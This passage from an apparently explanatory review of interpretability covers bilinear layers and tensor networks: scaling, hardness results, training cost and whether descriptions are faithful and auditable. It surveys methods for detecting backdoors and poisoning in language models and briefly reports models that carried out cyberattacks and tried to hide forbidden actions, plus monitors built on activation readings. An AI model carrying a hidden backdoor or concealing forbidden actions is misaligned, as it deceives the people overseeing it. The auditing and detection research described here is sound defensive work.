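To test how much the assumption matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawn from nine different distributions. They compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the outputs on the actual inputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always $-10$. Because that number is almost never the second-largest, many of the weights stop affecting the result. Images with constant margins resemble this case more than the other eight. In six of the nine cases, the networks reached only about 50% accuracy or less, because a bilinear layer without constants can't distinguish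 $x$ from $-x$.

Using a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real data instead would make the score reflect ordinary behaviour more closely, but would give less weight to the unusual inputs that an auditor worries about.

### Finding a difference without knowing what it does

The planted diamond was detectable because the researchers had checkpoints from before the attack. Outside auditors often have no such reference. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests ways of finding poisoned language models, says that defenders can't assume they have a clean version of the model. In an earlier test that Bulut describes, a language model examined the weights of small fine-tuned models. It picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when shown a clean one next to it, but flagged only 2 of the 17 when it judged each model alone.

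Even with a reference, tensor similarity shows only that the function changed and which outputs are affected, so it would have pointed to the digit 9 but not to the diamond. Methods for ordinary language models are meant to describe the change itself. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained a shared dictionary on the activations of a model before and after fine-tuning. In ten test cases, on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they found latents that caused the new behaviour. The best method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested decodes the change in the weights into words. In 11 of 12 settings, at least one of the first ten words identified the backdoor.

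These methods work on much larger models, but they don't prove that nothing else has changed. For a single bilinear layer, the eigenvectors of $A-B$ could both show what changed and prove that nothing else did, because we can view them as images and they account for the entire difference. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest tracing changes to specific components as a next step, but their experiments mostly show that changes can be detected.

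## How far do these methods scale?

Researchers have looked for circuits in bilinear language models with at most 335 million parameters, while Tarasov and colleagues put today's production models at tens to hundreds of billions. At half a billion parameters, a transformer built almost entirely from products needed only about 4% more training batches than a standard one to reach the same loss, so accuracy isn't the main reason for the gap in size. The exact algebra that makes these models attractive scales much less well. Some of its calculations are intractable for any large tensor, and others need more memory than any computer has unless one can avoid writing out the tensor.

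### Why a grid is harder than a chain

Contracting a chain requires storing only a small intermediate tensor. *Entanglement and tensor network states* (2013) explains that on a grid of $L$ by $L$ tensors, every order of contraction at some point produces a tensor whose number of loose legs is proportional to $L$. If that tensor has $L$ legs and the bond dimension is $\chi$, it has $\chi^L$ entries. For a grid that matches a 28-by-28 image, that is 268 million entries at bond dimension 2, which a laptop can handle, but about $2\times10^{25}$ at bond dimension 8.

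An efficient method for contracting every grid is unlikely to exist. In *The computational complexity of PEPS* (2007), Schuch, Wolf and colleagues turn a logical formula into a quantum circuit and the circuit into a grid, so that contracting the grid gives the formula's number of solutions. Exact contraction is therefore #P-hard, even at bond dimension 2, and approximating the result is as hard as approximating the number of solutions. *Nonstabilizerness of quantum tensor network states is intractable in two dimensions* (2026) cites a later proof that contraction is also hard for average grids if the error has to be small relative to the answer.

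Physicists contract grids approximately by merging one row into the next, truncating the bonds to their previous size, and repeating this for each row. The computation required by the best method in the 2013 review grows as the eighth power of the bond dimension, so doubling the bond dimension multiplies the computation by 256. The approximation works well for many physical systems because their entanglement is limited, but a trained network's entanglement may not be.

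The time needed to contract a network exactly depends on its treewidth, which measures how far the network is from being a tree. A chain has treewidth 1 and an $L$-by-$L$ grid has treewidth $L$. *Simulating quantum computation by contracting tensor networks* proves that an ordinary computer can simulate, in polynomial time, any quantum circuit whose treewidth grows at most logarithmically with its size. Chains, trees and narrow strips of a grid meet this condition.

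Stacked bilinear layers unfold into a tree. Contracting this tree is easy for one known input, because running the network does it while evaluating each layer only once. Summing over inputs is harder, because all the leaves must hold the same input, which connects them in loops.

This makes the sum much harder, as logical formulas show. For bits, $x_1x_2$ is AND and $1-x_1$ is NOT, so a deep enough bilinear network with added constants can evaluate any formula. As with the neural networks in the Shapley value results, its average output over all inputs is the fraction that satisfy the formula. Computing that average exactly is therefore as hard as counting the formula's solutions, which is #P-hard.

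### Questions that become hard with a third index

An SVD gives the rank of a matrix and the most the matrix can stretch a vector, which is its largest singular value. *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) proves that computing the equivalent quantities is NP-hard for tensors with just three indices, the kind that describes a bilinear layer.

A bilinear layer stores its tensor as a CP decomposition with one term per neuron. The CP rank is the smallest number of neurons that could store the same tensor, and finding it is NP-hard. Finding the input of length 1 that produces the longest output vector is also NP-hard, because it requires searching over inputs and output directions together. If we fix the output direction in advance, the input is easy to find because it is an eigenvector of that direction's interaction matrix.

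With two layers, even a single output is hard to analyse. The score is a polynomial of degree 4, and Hillar and Lim show that deciding whether such a polynomial can ever be negative is NP-hard. For one layer without constants, we can answer the same question just by checking whether the interaction matrix has a negative eigenvalue.

Tensors also have eigenvectors of their own, but a typical tensor has exponentially many, so even listing them is impractical for a wide layer.

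All these results describe the worst case, and trained layers may be much easier. A search that starts from many random inputs and improves each one step by step may well find the largest output, but it can't prove that no larger one exists.

### When there is no best approximation

By the Eckart–Young theorem, every matrix has a best approximation of any given rank. Tensors with more indices may not have one, as de Silva and Lim showed in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*. Their main example includes the table of three-bit strings with exactly one 1. An exact CP decomposition of this table needs three terms. Now consider an approximation with two:

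$$n\,(1,\tfrac1n)\circ(1,\tfrac1n)\circ(1,\tfrac1n)\;-\;n\,(1,0)\circ(1,0)\circ(1,0).$$

The entries for 000 and the strings with a single 1 are correct. The other entries should all be 0, but those for strings with two 1s are $1/n$ and the one for 111 is $1/n^2$. At $n=10$ these errors are 0.1 and 0.01, and at $n=1{,}000$ they are 0.001 and 0.000001. A sum of two terms can get as close to the table as we like but never equal it, so there is no best choice of two terms.

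As the fit improves, the two terms become very large and nearly cancel, so the table's content lies in the small difference between them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to read the terms as features. Limiting the size of the terms guarantees that a best approximation exists, but that approximation then depends on the limit.

De Silva and Lim prove that among three-index tables of any size, those without a best two-term approximation fill a positive volume, so a random table has some chance of being one of them. No 2-by-2-by-2 table of rank 3 has a best two-term approximation.

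A chain avoids the problem. The same table has an exact MPS of bond dimension 2, and *Post-Processing of High-Dimensional Data* (2019) cites a proof that a best MPS approximation with given bond dimensions always exists. Repeated SVDs don't necessarily find it, but for $N$ indices their error is at most $\sqrt{N-1}$ times the smallest possible (4.4 times for twenty bits), according to *Tensor product methods and entanglement optimization for ab initio quantum chemistry* (2014). Networks with loops, however, may lack a best approximation, as *Complex best $r$-term approximations almost always exist in finite dimensions* (2017) notes.

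| Shape | Exact contraction | Smallest exact size | Best approximation of a given size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP | Easy | NP-hard to find | May not exist |
| Chain or tree | Easy | SVDs give it | Always exists |
| Grid | #P-hard | No single answer in general | May not exist |

Computing the SVDs from a full table takes time exponential in the number of indices. Sparsity hardly helps, because the first SVD generally destroys it, according to *A Randomized Tensor Train Singular Value Decomposition* (2017). If the tensor is already a chain, truncating it takes time that grows only linearly with its length. In practice, then, one has to start with the tensor in a compact form and keep it in that form throughout.

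### One layer at width 4,096

Bilinear layers come in a compact form. Suppose a layer's inputs and outputs have 4,096 components, a common width for language models with several billion parameters, and that it has 16,384 neurons. The full tensor is far larger than the matrices that define it:

| Object | Entries | Memory in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full tensor | 69 billion | 275 GB |
| The three weight matrices | 201 million | 0.8 GB |
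| Interaction matrix for one output direction | 17 million | 67 MB |
| Overlaps between all pairs of neurons | 268 million | 1.1 GB |
| Tensor rewritten for 65,536 SAE latents | 280 trillion | 1.1 million GB |

The full tensor is too large for the memory of most graphics processors, and using its symmetry would only halve it. But we rarely need all of it. To get the interaction matrix for an output direction $u$, we weight each neuron by its contribution to $u$ and multiply two of the weight matrices together:

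$$Q=W^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(P^\top u)\,V .$$

This takes about 275 billion multiplications, or well under a second on a graphics processor. Symmetrising the result and finding its eigenvectors takes seconds.

We can also find the most important output directions without the tensor. The SVD that ranks them seems to require a matrix with 4,096 rows and 17 million columns. However, its left singular vectors depend only on the dot products between rows, and we can compute those from the overlaps between neurons,

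$$G_{ab}=\tfrac12\big[(w_a\cdot w_b)(v_a\cdot v_b)+(w_a\cdot v_b)(v_a\cdot w_b)\big].$$

The dot products are the entries of $PGP^\top$, which is only 4,096 by 4,096.

Writing out the whole tensor in terms of SAE latents would take more than a million gigabytes. But each entry is a sum over neurons, so we can compute entries as needed for the few latents active on a token.

Another exact calculation concerns interventions. Researchers sometimes add a vector $d$ to a model's activations to steer its behaviour. If $B(x,y)$ is the layer's symmetric tensor contracted with $x$ and $y$, the new output is

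$$B(x+d,\,x+d)=B(x,x)+2B(x,d)+B(d,d).$$

The last term is a fixed vector, and the middle term is a fixed matrix applied to $x$. We can compute both from the weights before seeing any input. With ReLU this isn't possible, because adding $d$ may switch neurons on or off depending on $x$.

A single layer at this width is therefore manageable. It is depth that makes the full tensor hopeless.

### Twelve blocks have degree one trillion

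To make a whole transformer polynomial, we also have to replace the softmax in its attention layers. Bilinear attention gives each head two sets of queries and keys and multiplies their scores:

$$y_i=\sum_j (q_i\cdot k_j)(q'_i\cdot k'_j)\,v_j .$$

Unlike softmax weights, these products can be negative and needn't add up to 1, so one token can receive a large weight without reducing the weights of others. The output is also very sensitive to the scale of the input. All five vectors in each term are linear in the input, so the output has degree 5, and doubling the input multiplies the output by 32.

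A bilinear layer then doubles the degree. One block of an attention layer and a bilinear layer has degree 10, two blocks have degree 100, and twelve have degree $10^{12}$. The residual stream adds terms of lower degree but doesn't remove the highest ones.

GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has twelve blocks and uses vectors of 768 components. For a text of one token, the full weight tensor of a polynomial model this size would have $768^{10^{12}}$ entries, a number with about 2.9 trillion digits. Merging the entries that multiply the same product of inputs would still leave more than $10^{7000}$ coefficients, although the network that computes this polynomial has fewer than 200 million weights.

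We can still calculate properties of the polynomial by working through the network one layer at a time. Tensor similarity does this with one small matrix per layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that it "scales unchanged to deeper transformers", but the transformer in their experiment has only two attention layers, which make it a polynomial of degree 25. More layers give a network more ways to rearrange the same computation, which can lower the similarity score. This is a more serious concern for deeper models than computing resources, which are unlikely to be the problem.

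The truncation algorithm for $\chi$-nets also works layer by layer, but the compute it needs grows as the fourth power of the width. Going from 256 components, as in the house-number classifier, to 4,096 would multiply the compute per layer by 65,536.

### What bilinear layers cost in training

Few people will use a model that performs much worse than the alternatives, even if it is perfectly readable. Bilinear layers have looked competitive since Shazeer's 2020 comparison, in which their loss was between that of ReLU layers and that of SwiGLU layers.

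*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* also tests training cost on six-layer models with about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with a gated ReLU layer and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's final loss. When all three models trained for the same amount of time, their losses were 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336. Bilinear layers take less time per step because they have no activation function to compute, and this made up for learning slightly less from each example. Faster code for the activation functions could bring back the difference in loss.

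### What bilinear attention costs

Removing softmax from attention is a bigger change. In an informal experiment from 2026, a researcher trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text until their loss reached 3.0. The models combined either SwiGLU or bilinear layers with either softmax or bilinear attention. Swapping SwiGLU for bilinear layers made almost no difference to the number of batches needed. The model with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches than the one with SwiGLU and softmax attention.

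The researcher's own estimate of the true difference is much wider, from 15% worse to 10% better. There are several reasons for this uncertainty:

- The second set of queries and keys gave the models with bilinear attention about 10% more parameters.
- Softmax attention ran on highly optimised code, so the researcher compared the number of batches and assumed that each took equally long.
- At the size of GPT-2 Small, the versions with bilinear attention did much worse. This might suggest that bilinear attention improves with scale, but the training recipe had been tuned for softmax models of exactly that size.

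The models also weren't fully polynomial, because they divided their queries and keys by a quantity that depends on the input. This helps keep the scores in a manageable range, which matters when doubling the input multiplies the output by 32. We don't know what the result would be without this division.

For long texts, bilinear attention could even be faster. The product of two dot products is itself a dot product between longer vectors:

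$$(q_i\cdot k_j)(q'_i\cdot k'_j)=\tilde q_i\cdot\tilde k_j ,$$

where $\tilde q_i$ lists every product of a component of $q_i$ with a component of $q'_i$, and $\tilde k_j$ does the same for the keys. We can therefore add up the combinations of $\tilde k_j$ and $v_j$ over all earlier tokens once, keep a running total, and contract it with each new $\tilde q_i$. Softmax doesn't allow this, because it has to exponentiate each score separately.

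With $T$ tokens and $h$ components per query, the running total takes on the order of $Th^3$ multiplications, while comparing every pair of tokens takes on the order of $T^2h$. The running total needs fewer multiplications once $T$ exceeds $h^2$, which is 16,384 tokens for $h=128$, a common size. The figure of 1,600 in the write-up of the experiment is an arithmetic slip. At a million tokens, the running total needs about 61 times fewer multiplications.

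However, with bilinear attention, the table of attention weights between all pairs of tokens has rank at most $h^2$, while softmax can produce a table of full rank. This limit begins to matter at the same text length at which keeping a running total takes less computation than comparing every pair of tokens. Nobody has shown that a language model with bilinear attention works well on texts that long.

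### Memory saved and speed gained

Another way to put tensor networks into a language model is to keep its activation functions and factorise its weight matrices. This makes the model smaller but not necessarily faster. Tarasov and colleagues measure the difference with what they call the compression-realization gap:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{memory of the original}\,/\,\text{memory of the factorised model}}{\text{time of the original}\,/\,\text{time of the factorised model}} .$$

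If factorising halves the memory but leaves the running time unchanged, the gap is 2. It is 1 when the speedup matches the compression.

The gap has two sources. A factorised layer may save less arithmetic than memory, because its small tensors take part in many multiplications. It may also use the hardware less efficiently, because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large matrices, and a chain of small contractions leaves much of the chip idle.

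Tarasov and colleagues tested four kinds of factorisation on GPT-2 Small's weight matrices, which made the model 1.2 to 1.8 times smaller overall. Processing one text at a time, the factorised models took 2.5 to 5.2 times as long as the original. Compiling the code, which removes much of the overhead of launching many small operations, reduced this to 1.3 to 1.8 times. With compiled code and 32 texts at once, the MPS version took 67 milliseconds against the original's 86, and the other versions were within 6% of the original.

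They also trained the models from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens. The table compares versions with similar numbers of weights, not counting the word vectors:

| How the model stores its weight matrices | Weights | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 85 million | 3.345 |
| Matrix product operator with two tensors | 33–35 million | 3.559 |
| Product of two thin matrices | 33–35 million | 3.621 |
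| Matrix product operator with three tensors | 33–35 million | 3.769 |
| MPS, input indices before output indices | 33–35 million | 3.874 |

The MPS was the fastest version and the least accurate. It puts all of the matrix's inputs on one side of its middle bond and all of the outputs on the other, so the bond dimension limits the rank of the matrix. Rank can't be the whole explanation, though, because the operator with three tensors had full rank in the examined matrices and still did worse than an ordinary low-rank factorisation into two thin matrices. All the models used the same training recipe and a single bond dimension throughout, so better choices might change the order.

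Hamreras and colleagues, some of whom work for the tensor network company Multiverse Computing, concede that factorised networks are still little used despite encouraging results. It is also unclear how the comparison would change at larger sizes. Tarasov and colleagues note that most academic groups cannot afford to train such models from scratch at several scales.

### The largest models so far

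The size record depends on how much of the model has to be a tensor network. The largest fully polynomial language models found in a literature search have about 1.4 billion parameters. *Power-Softmax* (2024) developed them to run on encrypted data, not for interpretability. On encrypted data, a computer can add and multiply but can't directly evaluate an exponential. The paper presents them as the first polynomial language models with reasoning abilities, but leaves a full test of how well they generate text to future work.

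| Model | Parameters | What is polynomial or factorised |
|---|---|---|
| *Power-Softmax* | 1.4 billion | The whole network is polynomial |
| TinyLlama after fine-tuning | 1.1 billion | Bilinear layers, but softmax attention |
| The 2026 experiment | About 500 million | Bilinear layers and attention, but not all the rescaling |
| Largest model with analysed bilinear layers | 335 million | Bilinear layers, but softmax attention |

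The largest model is much bigger if we include those in which only the weight matrices are factorised. Tarasov and colleagues describe Minima, a compression system tested on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It combines several tensor formats with brief retraining and custom GPU code. The compressed model still has its activation functions and softmax, so none of the exact calculations for polynomial models apply to it as a whole.

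Some advocates don't think tensor networks need to compete with the largest models. *If you’re interpreting <1B parameter models, you should use a tensor transformer* addresses researchers who already study small models. For them, a few percent more training is a small drawback, and in return they can use linear algebra on every layer. But their findings may not carry over to the softmax and SwiGLU models that people use. The post's discussion also raises the possibility of small models that each do one job, such as running part of an electricity grid, where reliability would matter more than breadth. Researchers could then study the same model that people use.

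## Are the resulting descriptions faithful and auditable?

Anyone who has the weights of a single bilinear layer can check exactly whether a description of it gives the right outputs. It is much less certain that such descriptions match the steps a network takes, or that people understand them. Researchers have turned explanations into proofs about a few toy networks, but apparently never about a trained bilinear model.

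### Four separate properties

Ideally, a description of a network would represent the network's function exactly, match its internal steps, make sense to a person, and be auditable by a third party. People can easily mistake evidence of one of these properties for evidence of another. For instance, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues presented their test as a test of two networks' "internal logic", but it tests whether the networks compute the same function.

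Earlier examples show that a description can have some of these properties but not others. A parity chain in a scrambled gauge is exact and easy to check, but unreadable. The rule "1 if the number of 1s is even" is readable but doesn't describe how the chain computes it. The label on a latent is also readable, but it is hard to check.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose conditions that would make interpretability testable. In their view, a user must be able to predict the model's outputs, but this is not enough, because the user may still not know how the model works inside. Interpretability also depends on the user. Someone who can only reason in linear terms needs a linear model, so a physicist might understand a sum of squares that a safety inspector would not.

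The table applies the four properties to the main methods from earlier sections. It leaves out tensor similarity, which compares two networks without describing either.

| Method | Equals the function | Matches the internal steps | Makes sense to a person | Third party can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained MPS or tree | Yes, it is the model | Yes, in one of many gauges | In small cases like parity | Yes, by contraction |
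| Exact Shapley values | No, they summarise one prediction | No | Yes, as scores | Yes, for an MPS and a stated distribution |
| MPS fitted to a network's outputs | Approximately, sometimes badly | No | Not shown | Only on samples |
| Polynomial fitted to a layer | Approximately, on typical inputs | Not shown | Partly | Average error only |
| Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer | Yes, with all of them | The layer's, not its neurons' | Often, for images | Yes, from the weights |
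| ODT on stacked bilinear layers | Yes, before truncation | Layer by layer | If early layers are nearly linear | Yes, but the output bound is loose |
| Interactions between SAE latents | Partly, since the SAE has errors | Partly | In a hand-picked circuit | The interactions, not the labels |
| Polynomial autoencoders | No, they describe activations | Untested | In selected examples | The error, not the labels |

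No method gets a plain yes in every column. The eigenvectors come closest, for image classifiers with one bilinear layer.

### Explanations as short descriptions

Gauderis and colleagues tried to put faithfulness and simplicity into a single framework. They treat a network as a wiring diagram plus a function for each part of the diagram. An explanation describes each part in human terms, and it counts as faithful if one can rebuild the part from its description with an error of at most $\varepsilon$:

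$$d\big(f,\ \mathrm{rebuild}(\mathrm{explain}(f))\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every part }f.$$

The distance $d$ depends on what the user cares about. It can measure error only on ordinary data, or also when someone changes the activations. Describing a part as "a mathematical function" is true but fails the test, because nobody could rebuild the part from that description. The description "Swap the two components if the bit is 1" passes with zero error.

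If the description of every part is exact, so is the description of the whole network, so this condition includes behavioural faithfulness. If the tolerance is above zero, small errors can grow as they pass through the network. In a stack of bilinear layers, a 10% error in the first layer's output can become 21% after the second layer, 46% after the third and 114% after the fourth, even if the later layers are described exactly. Gauderis and colleagues don't give a bound on this growth.

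Among faithful explanations, they prefer the shortest. They measure length in bits and add up three costs:

$$L=L(\text{wiring})+\sum_f L(f)+L(\text{interpretation}).$$

The last term is the length of the translation from the parts into human concepts. Gauderis and colleagues prove that $L$ is at least the length of the shortest description of the explanation, because anyone who has the wiring, the parts and the translation can derive the explanation from them.

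The worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. Describing it takes 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in the diagram. The classifier takes 2,096 bits to describe as a single matrix and 1,824 bits with its original wiring, in which the colour output receives a hidden vector it doesn't need. Removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits and shows that the network computes animal and colour separately.

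These totals leave out the human term. A shorter decomposition could have parts that are harder to understand, and it is a better explanation only if it saves more bits than the extra bits needed for translation. Gauderis and colleagues show that this always holds if the code that measures length ranks decompositions in the same order as their ease of interpretation, but whether it does so is most of what we wanted to find out.

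They hope that such a code exists because of a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which holds roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its domain. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, and none of their proofs depend on it. Their theorems are about the length of explanations. They didn't measure anyone's understanding, so somebody still has to show that shorter explanations help people.

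### An exact rewriting can be as long as the weights

A full eigendecomposition is exact, but it only rearranges the weights. An unrestricted quadratic score on 784 pixels has 307,720 coefficients, and its eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors together have the same number of degrees of freedom. The description is no smaller until we drop part of the decomposition.

Ten eigenvectors with their eigenvalues take 7,850 numbers, about 39 times fewer than the full symmetric weight matrix. In the digit classifiers, keeping only these reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The algebra can find a short description if a few directions dominate, but it can't make a complicated function simple. We can also calculate how much of the weight matrix the description leaves out.

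### Many explanations fit equally well

Even a short, accurate explanation may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic gates and counted all the explanations that meet the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR with everything else deleted. On average, there were 535.8 ways to assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons consistently with their activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

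They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may differ from language models, but they see no reason to assume that explanations become unique as networks grow. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid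 circuits.

Polynomial models remove some of this ambiguity. On bits, $(x_1-x_2)^2$ and $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ both compute XOR, so no test on bits can distinguish them. Their coefficients differ, however, and we can read those from the weights. But suppose we find the first polynomial. Expanding the square gives

$$(x_1-x_2)^2=x_1^2+x_2^2-2x_1x_2 .$$

Two analysts could give different but exact descriptions of the layer. One could say that it measures the difference between the bits, and the other that it counts the bits that are on and subtracts 2 if both are.

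Eigenvectors choose the first reading by convention, much as a canonical form chooses a gauge. A convention helps auditors because two people who apply it to the same weights get the same answer, at least when the eigenvalues are distinct. It doesn't show that the network works that way, because the interaction matrix doesn't record how the neurons divide the work. (Learned dictionaries don't even have the advantage of a convention, since their individual latents vary between training runs.)

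Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that we don't need a unique explanation if the one we have lets us predict and control the network. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose. An auditor looking for a backdoor can use any complete and correct description of the function the network computes. Someone who wants to know how further training will change the network probably needs to know the steps the network actually takes.

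### Explaining a different network

A replacement can give the right outputs but compute them differently from the original network. For example, the main eigenvector of the bilinear model that learned Casper's secret rule describes the rule well, but not the original network's steps.

Requiring every part to match would rule out such a replacement, but it would also rule out useful descriptions of mechanisms that span several layers. Gauderis and colleagues let users decide whether to require this. They treat networks trained to be readable as a limiting case, in which the analysis explains only the new network.

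This is a serious limitation for audits, because hardly any deployed model has bilinear layers. A bilinear layer also doesn't approximate a gated one with the same weights. If the input to TinyLlama's activation function is 4, the original function gives 3.93, while the linear function that replaces it gives 2. At $-4$, they give $-0.07$ and $-2$. Fine-tuning has to change the weights to compensate for these differences, and nobody has bounded how much the resulting model's behaviour can differ from the original's.

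The best reply is to deploy the audited model itself, as Pearce and colleagues suggested for TinyLlama. But developers would have to choose the architecture to suit the audit, and auditors would need the weights, which many developers keep secret.

### Bounds from the leftover weights

A description that accounts for only part of a layer could still support a guarantee. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* suggests that one could "plausibly prove bounds" on a layer's outputs by measuring the weights that a circuit leaves out. For one output direction, the calculation is short. Keep a few eigenvectors $e_i$ of the interaction matrix, and let $\rho$ be the largest of the remaining eigenvalues in absolute value. Then

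$$\Big|\,x^\top Qx-\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i(e_i\cdot x)^2\Big|\le\rho\,\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2,$$

where $x_\perp$ is the part of the input perpendicular to the kept eigenvectors.

Suppose an input has a squared length of 256, and we keep one unit eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.6. If the input's squared dot product with that eigenvector is 25, the eigenvector contributes $0.6\times25=15$ to the output. If no other eigenvalue exceeds 0.05 in size, the rest of the layer can add or subtract at most $0.05\times231=11.55$, so the output lies between 3.45 and 26.55. This holds for every input with the same length and the same squared dot product, including untested ones.

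The guarantee is also pessimistic. If about half the leftover eigenvalues are 0.05 and the other half are $-0.05$, their contributions mostly cancel, and the leftover on a random input is typically about 1. The guarantee is higher because it also covers the rare input on which they don't cancel.

The paper only suggests this use of the leftover weights, and a literature search found no one who had done this on a trained bilinear model. With several layers, the growth of errors described above would be a problem for the bounds.

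### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) went further with ordinary toy networks, training 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had a single attention head and no other layers. They found that the head gives far more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

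They turned this explanation into programs that calculate a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. A separate proof shows that each program's bound is valid for any weights. The simplest program runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and doesn't use the explanation. A shorter one separates the paths through the network and uses a convexity argument so that it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The shortest programs also rely on what the individual matrices do.

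| Proof | Operations, roughly | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the roles of the matrices | 2 million | 70.2% |

The bottom row gives the best average bound achieved by the shortest kind of proof. The networks' true accuracy was 99.9%, so using the explanation saved an enormous amount of computation but gave a weaker guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A proof can therefore help to grade an explanation, which is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging how accurate and simple mechanistic explanations are in general.

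Errors that seem harmless can make such a proof useless. The matrix that determines attention is a product of several smaller ones, and its largest singular value is about 620 times its second largest, so a rank-1 approximation of the product works fairly well. But when Gross and colleagues replaced each factor with a rank-1 approximation and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the error bound was orders of magnitude above the true error, too loose for the proof to guarantee anything meaningful. They suspect that such errors often cancel in practice for reasons that have no short explanation.

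Proofs can also expose gaps in explanations that looked convincing. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied ReLU networks that combine two permutations of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had explained such networks with different algorithms, but neither explanation alone led to a useful bound on accuracy.

Wu and colleagues found that the weights contain small sets of vectors that the permutations rearrange among themselves, a structure both papers had missed. They used it to build an idealised copy of each network. Their verifier calculates how far the copy scores the right answer above the others, and how much the real network's scores can differ from the copy's. If that difference is too small to change which answer scores highest, the real network must also be right. For 45% of the networks, this proved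 an accuracy of at least 95%, about three times faster than trying every input.

The verifier has to give a valid bound even if the explanation is false. An auditor needs this, because a wrong or dishonest explanation from a developer would at worst lead to a weak guarantee. However, the proof covers only the property that somebody chose to state, here accuracy on a task with 14,400 possible inputs. For a language model, even writing down the property to prove would be hard. A valid proof also doesn't show that people understand the explanation behind it.

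### Missing tests with people

The same literature search found no use of these tensor methods in blind audits, where outsiders look for a hidden flaw in a model they know nothing about. It also found no user studies of whether the resulting descriptions help people. In a simple study, participants could look at ten eigenvectors for each digit and predict the model's answers on new images. A second group would make the same predictions with an ordinary attribution map. This would directly test Barbiero and colleagues' first condition.

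The closest thing to an audit is an experiment in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. By reading a digit classifier's weights, the researchers found that it had overfitted to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images, a weakness that ordinary test images would hardly ever trigger. They designed a pattern for those pixels, and adding it to images made the classifier name the wrong digit. But the researchers had trained the classifier themselves, without regularisation, so they knew where to look.

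### Approximate tools for current models

Frontier laboratories need methods they can use before exact methods reach their models. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into understandable components and working out how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete accounts of mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were making progress.

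The update also gives practical reasons. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Anthropic already uses text-based readings of activations in its monitors, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

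The Jacobian lens, one of the new tools, shows how far this approach is from exact algebra. It reads out concepts from a model's middle layers by averaging Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives, over many positions in a set of texts. Some positions give very noisy derivatives, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into clusters and learn which clusters to discard. A single bilinear layer would not need this cleaning. Its derivatives are linear in the input, so their average is exactly the derivative at the average input. But the lens works on large models that people use, and it outputs words.

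Other researchers still hope to understand whole networks without changing the architecture. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable as they are, in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, networks may be readable without bilinear layers, and the main remaining advantage of exact algebra would be that outsiders can check the result.
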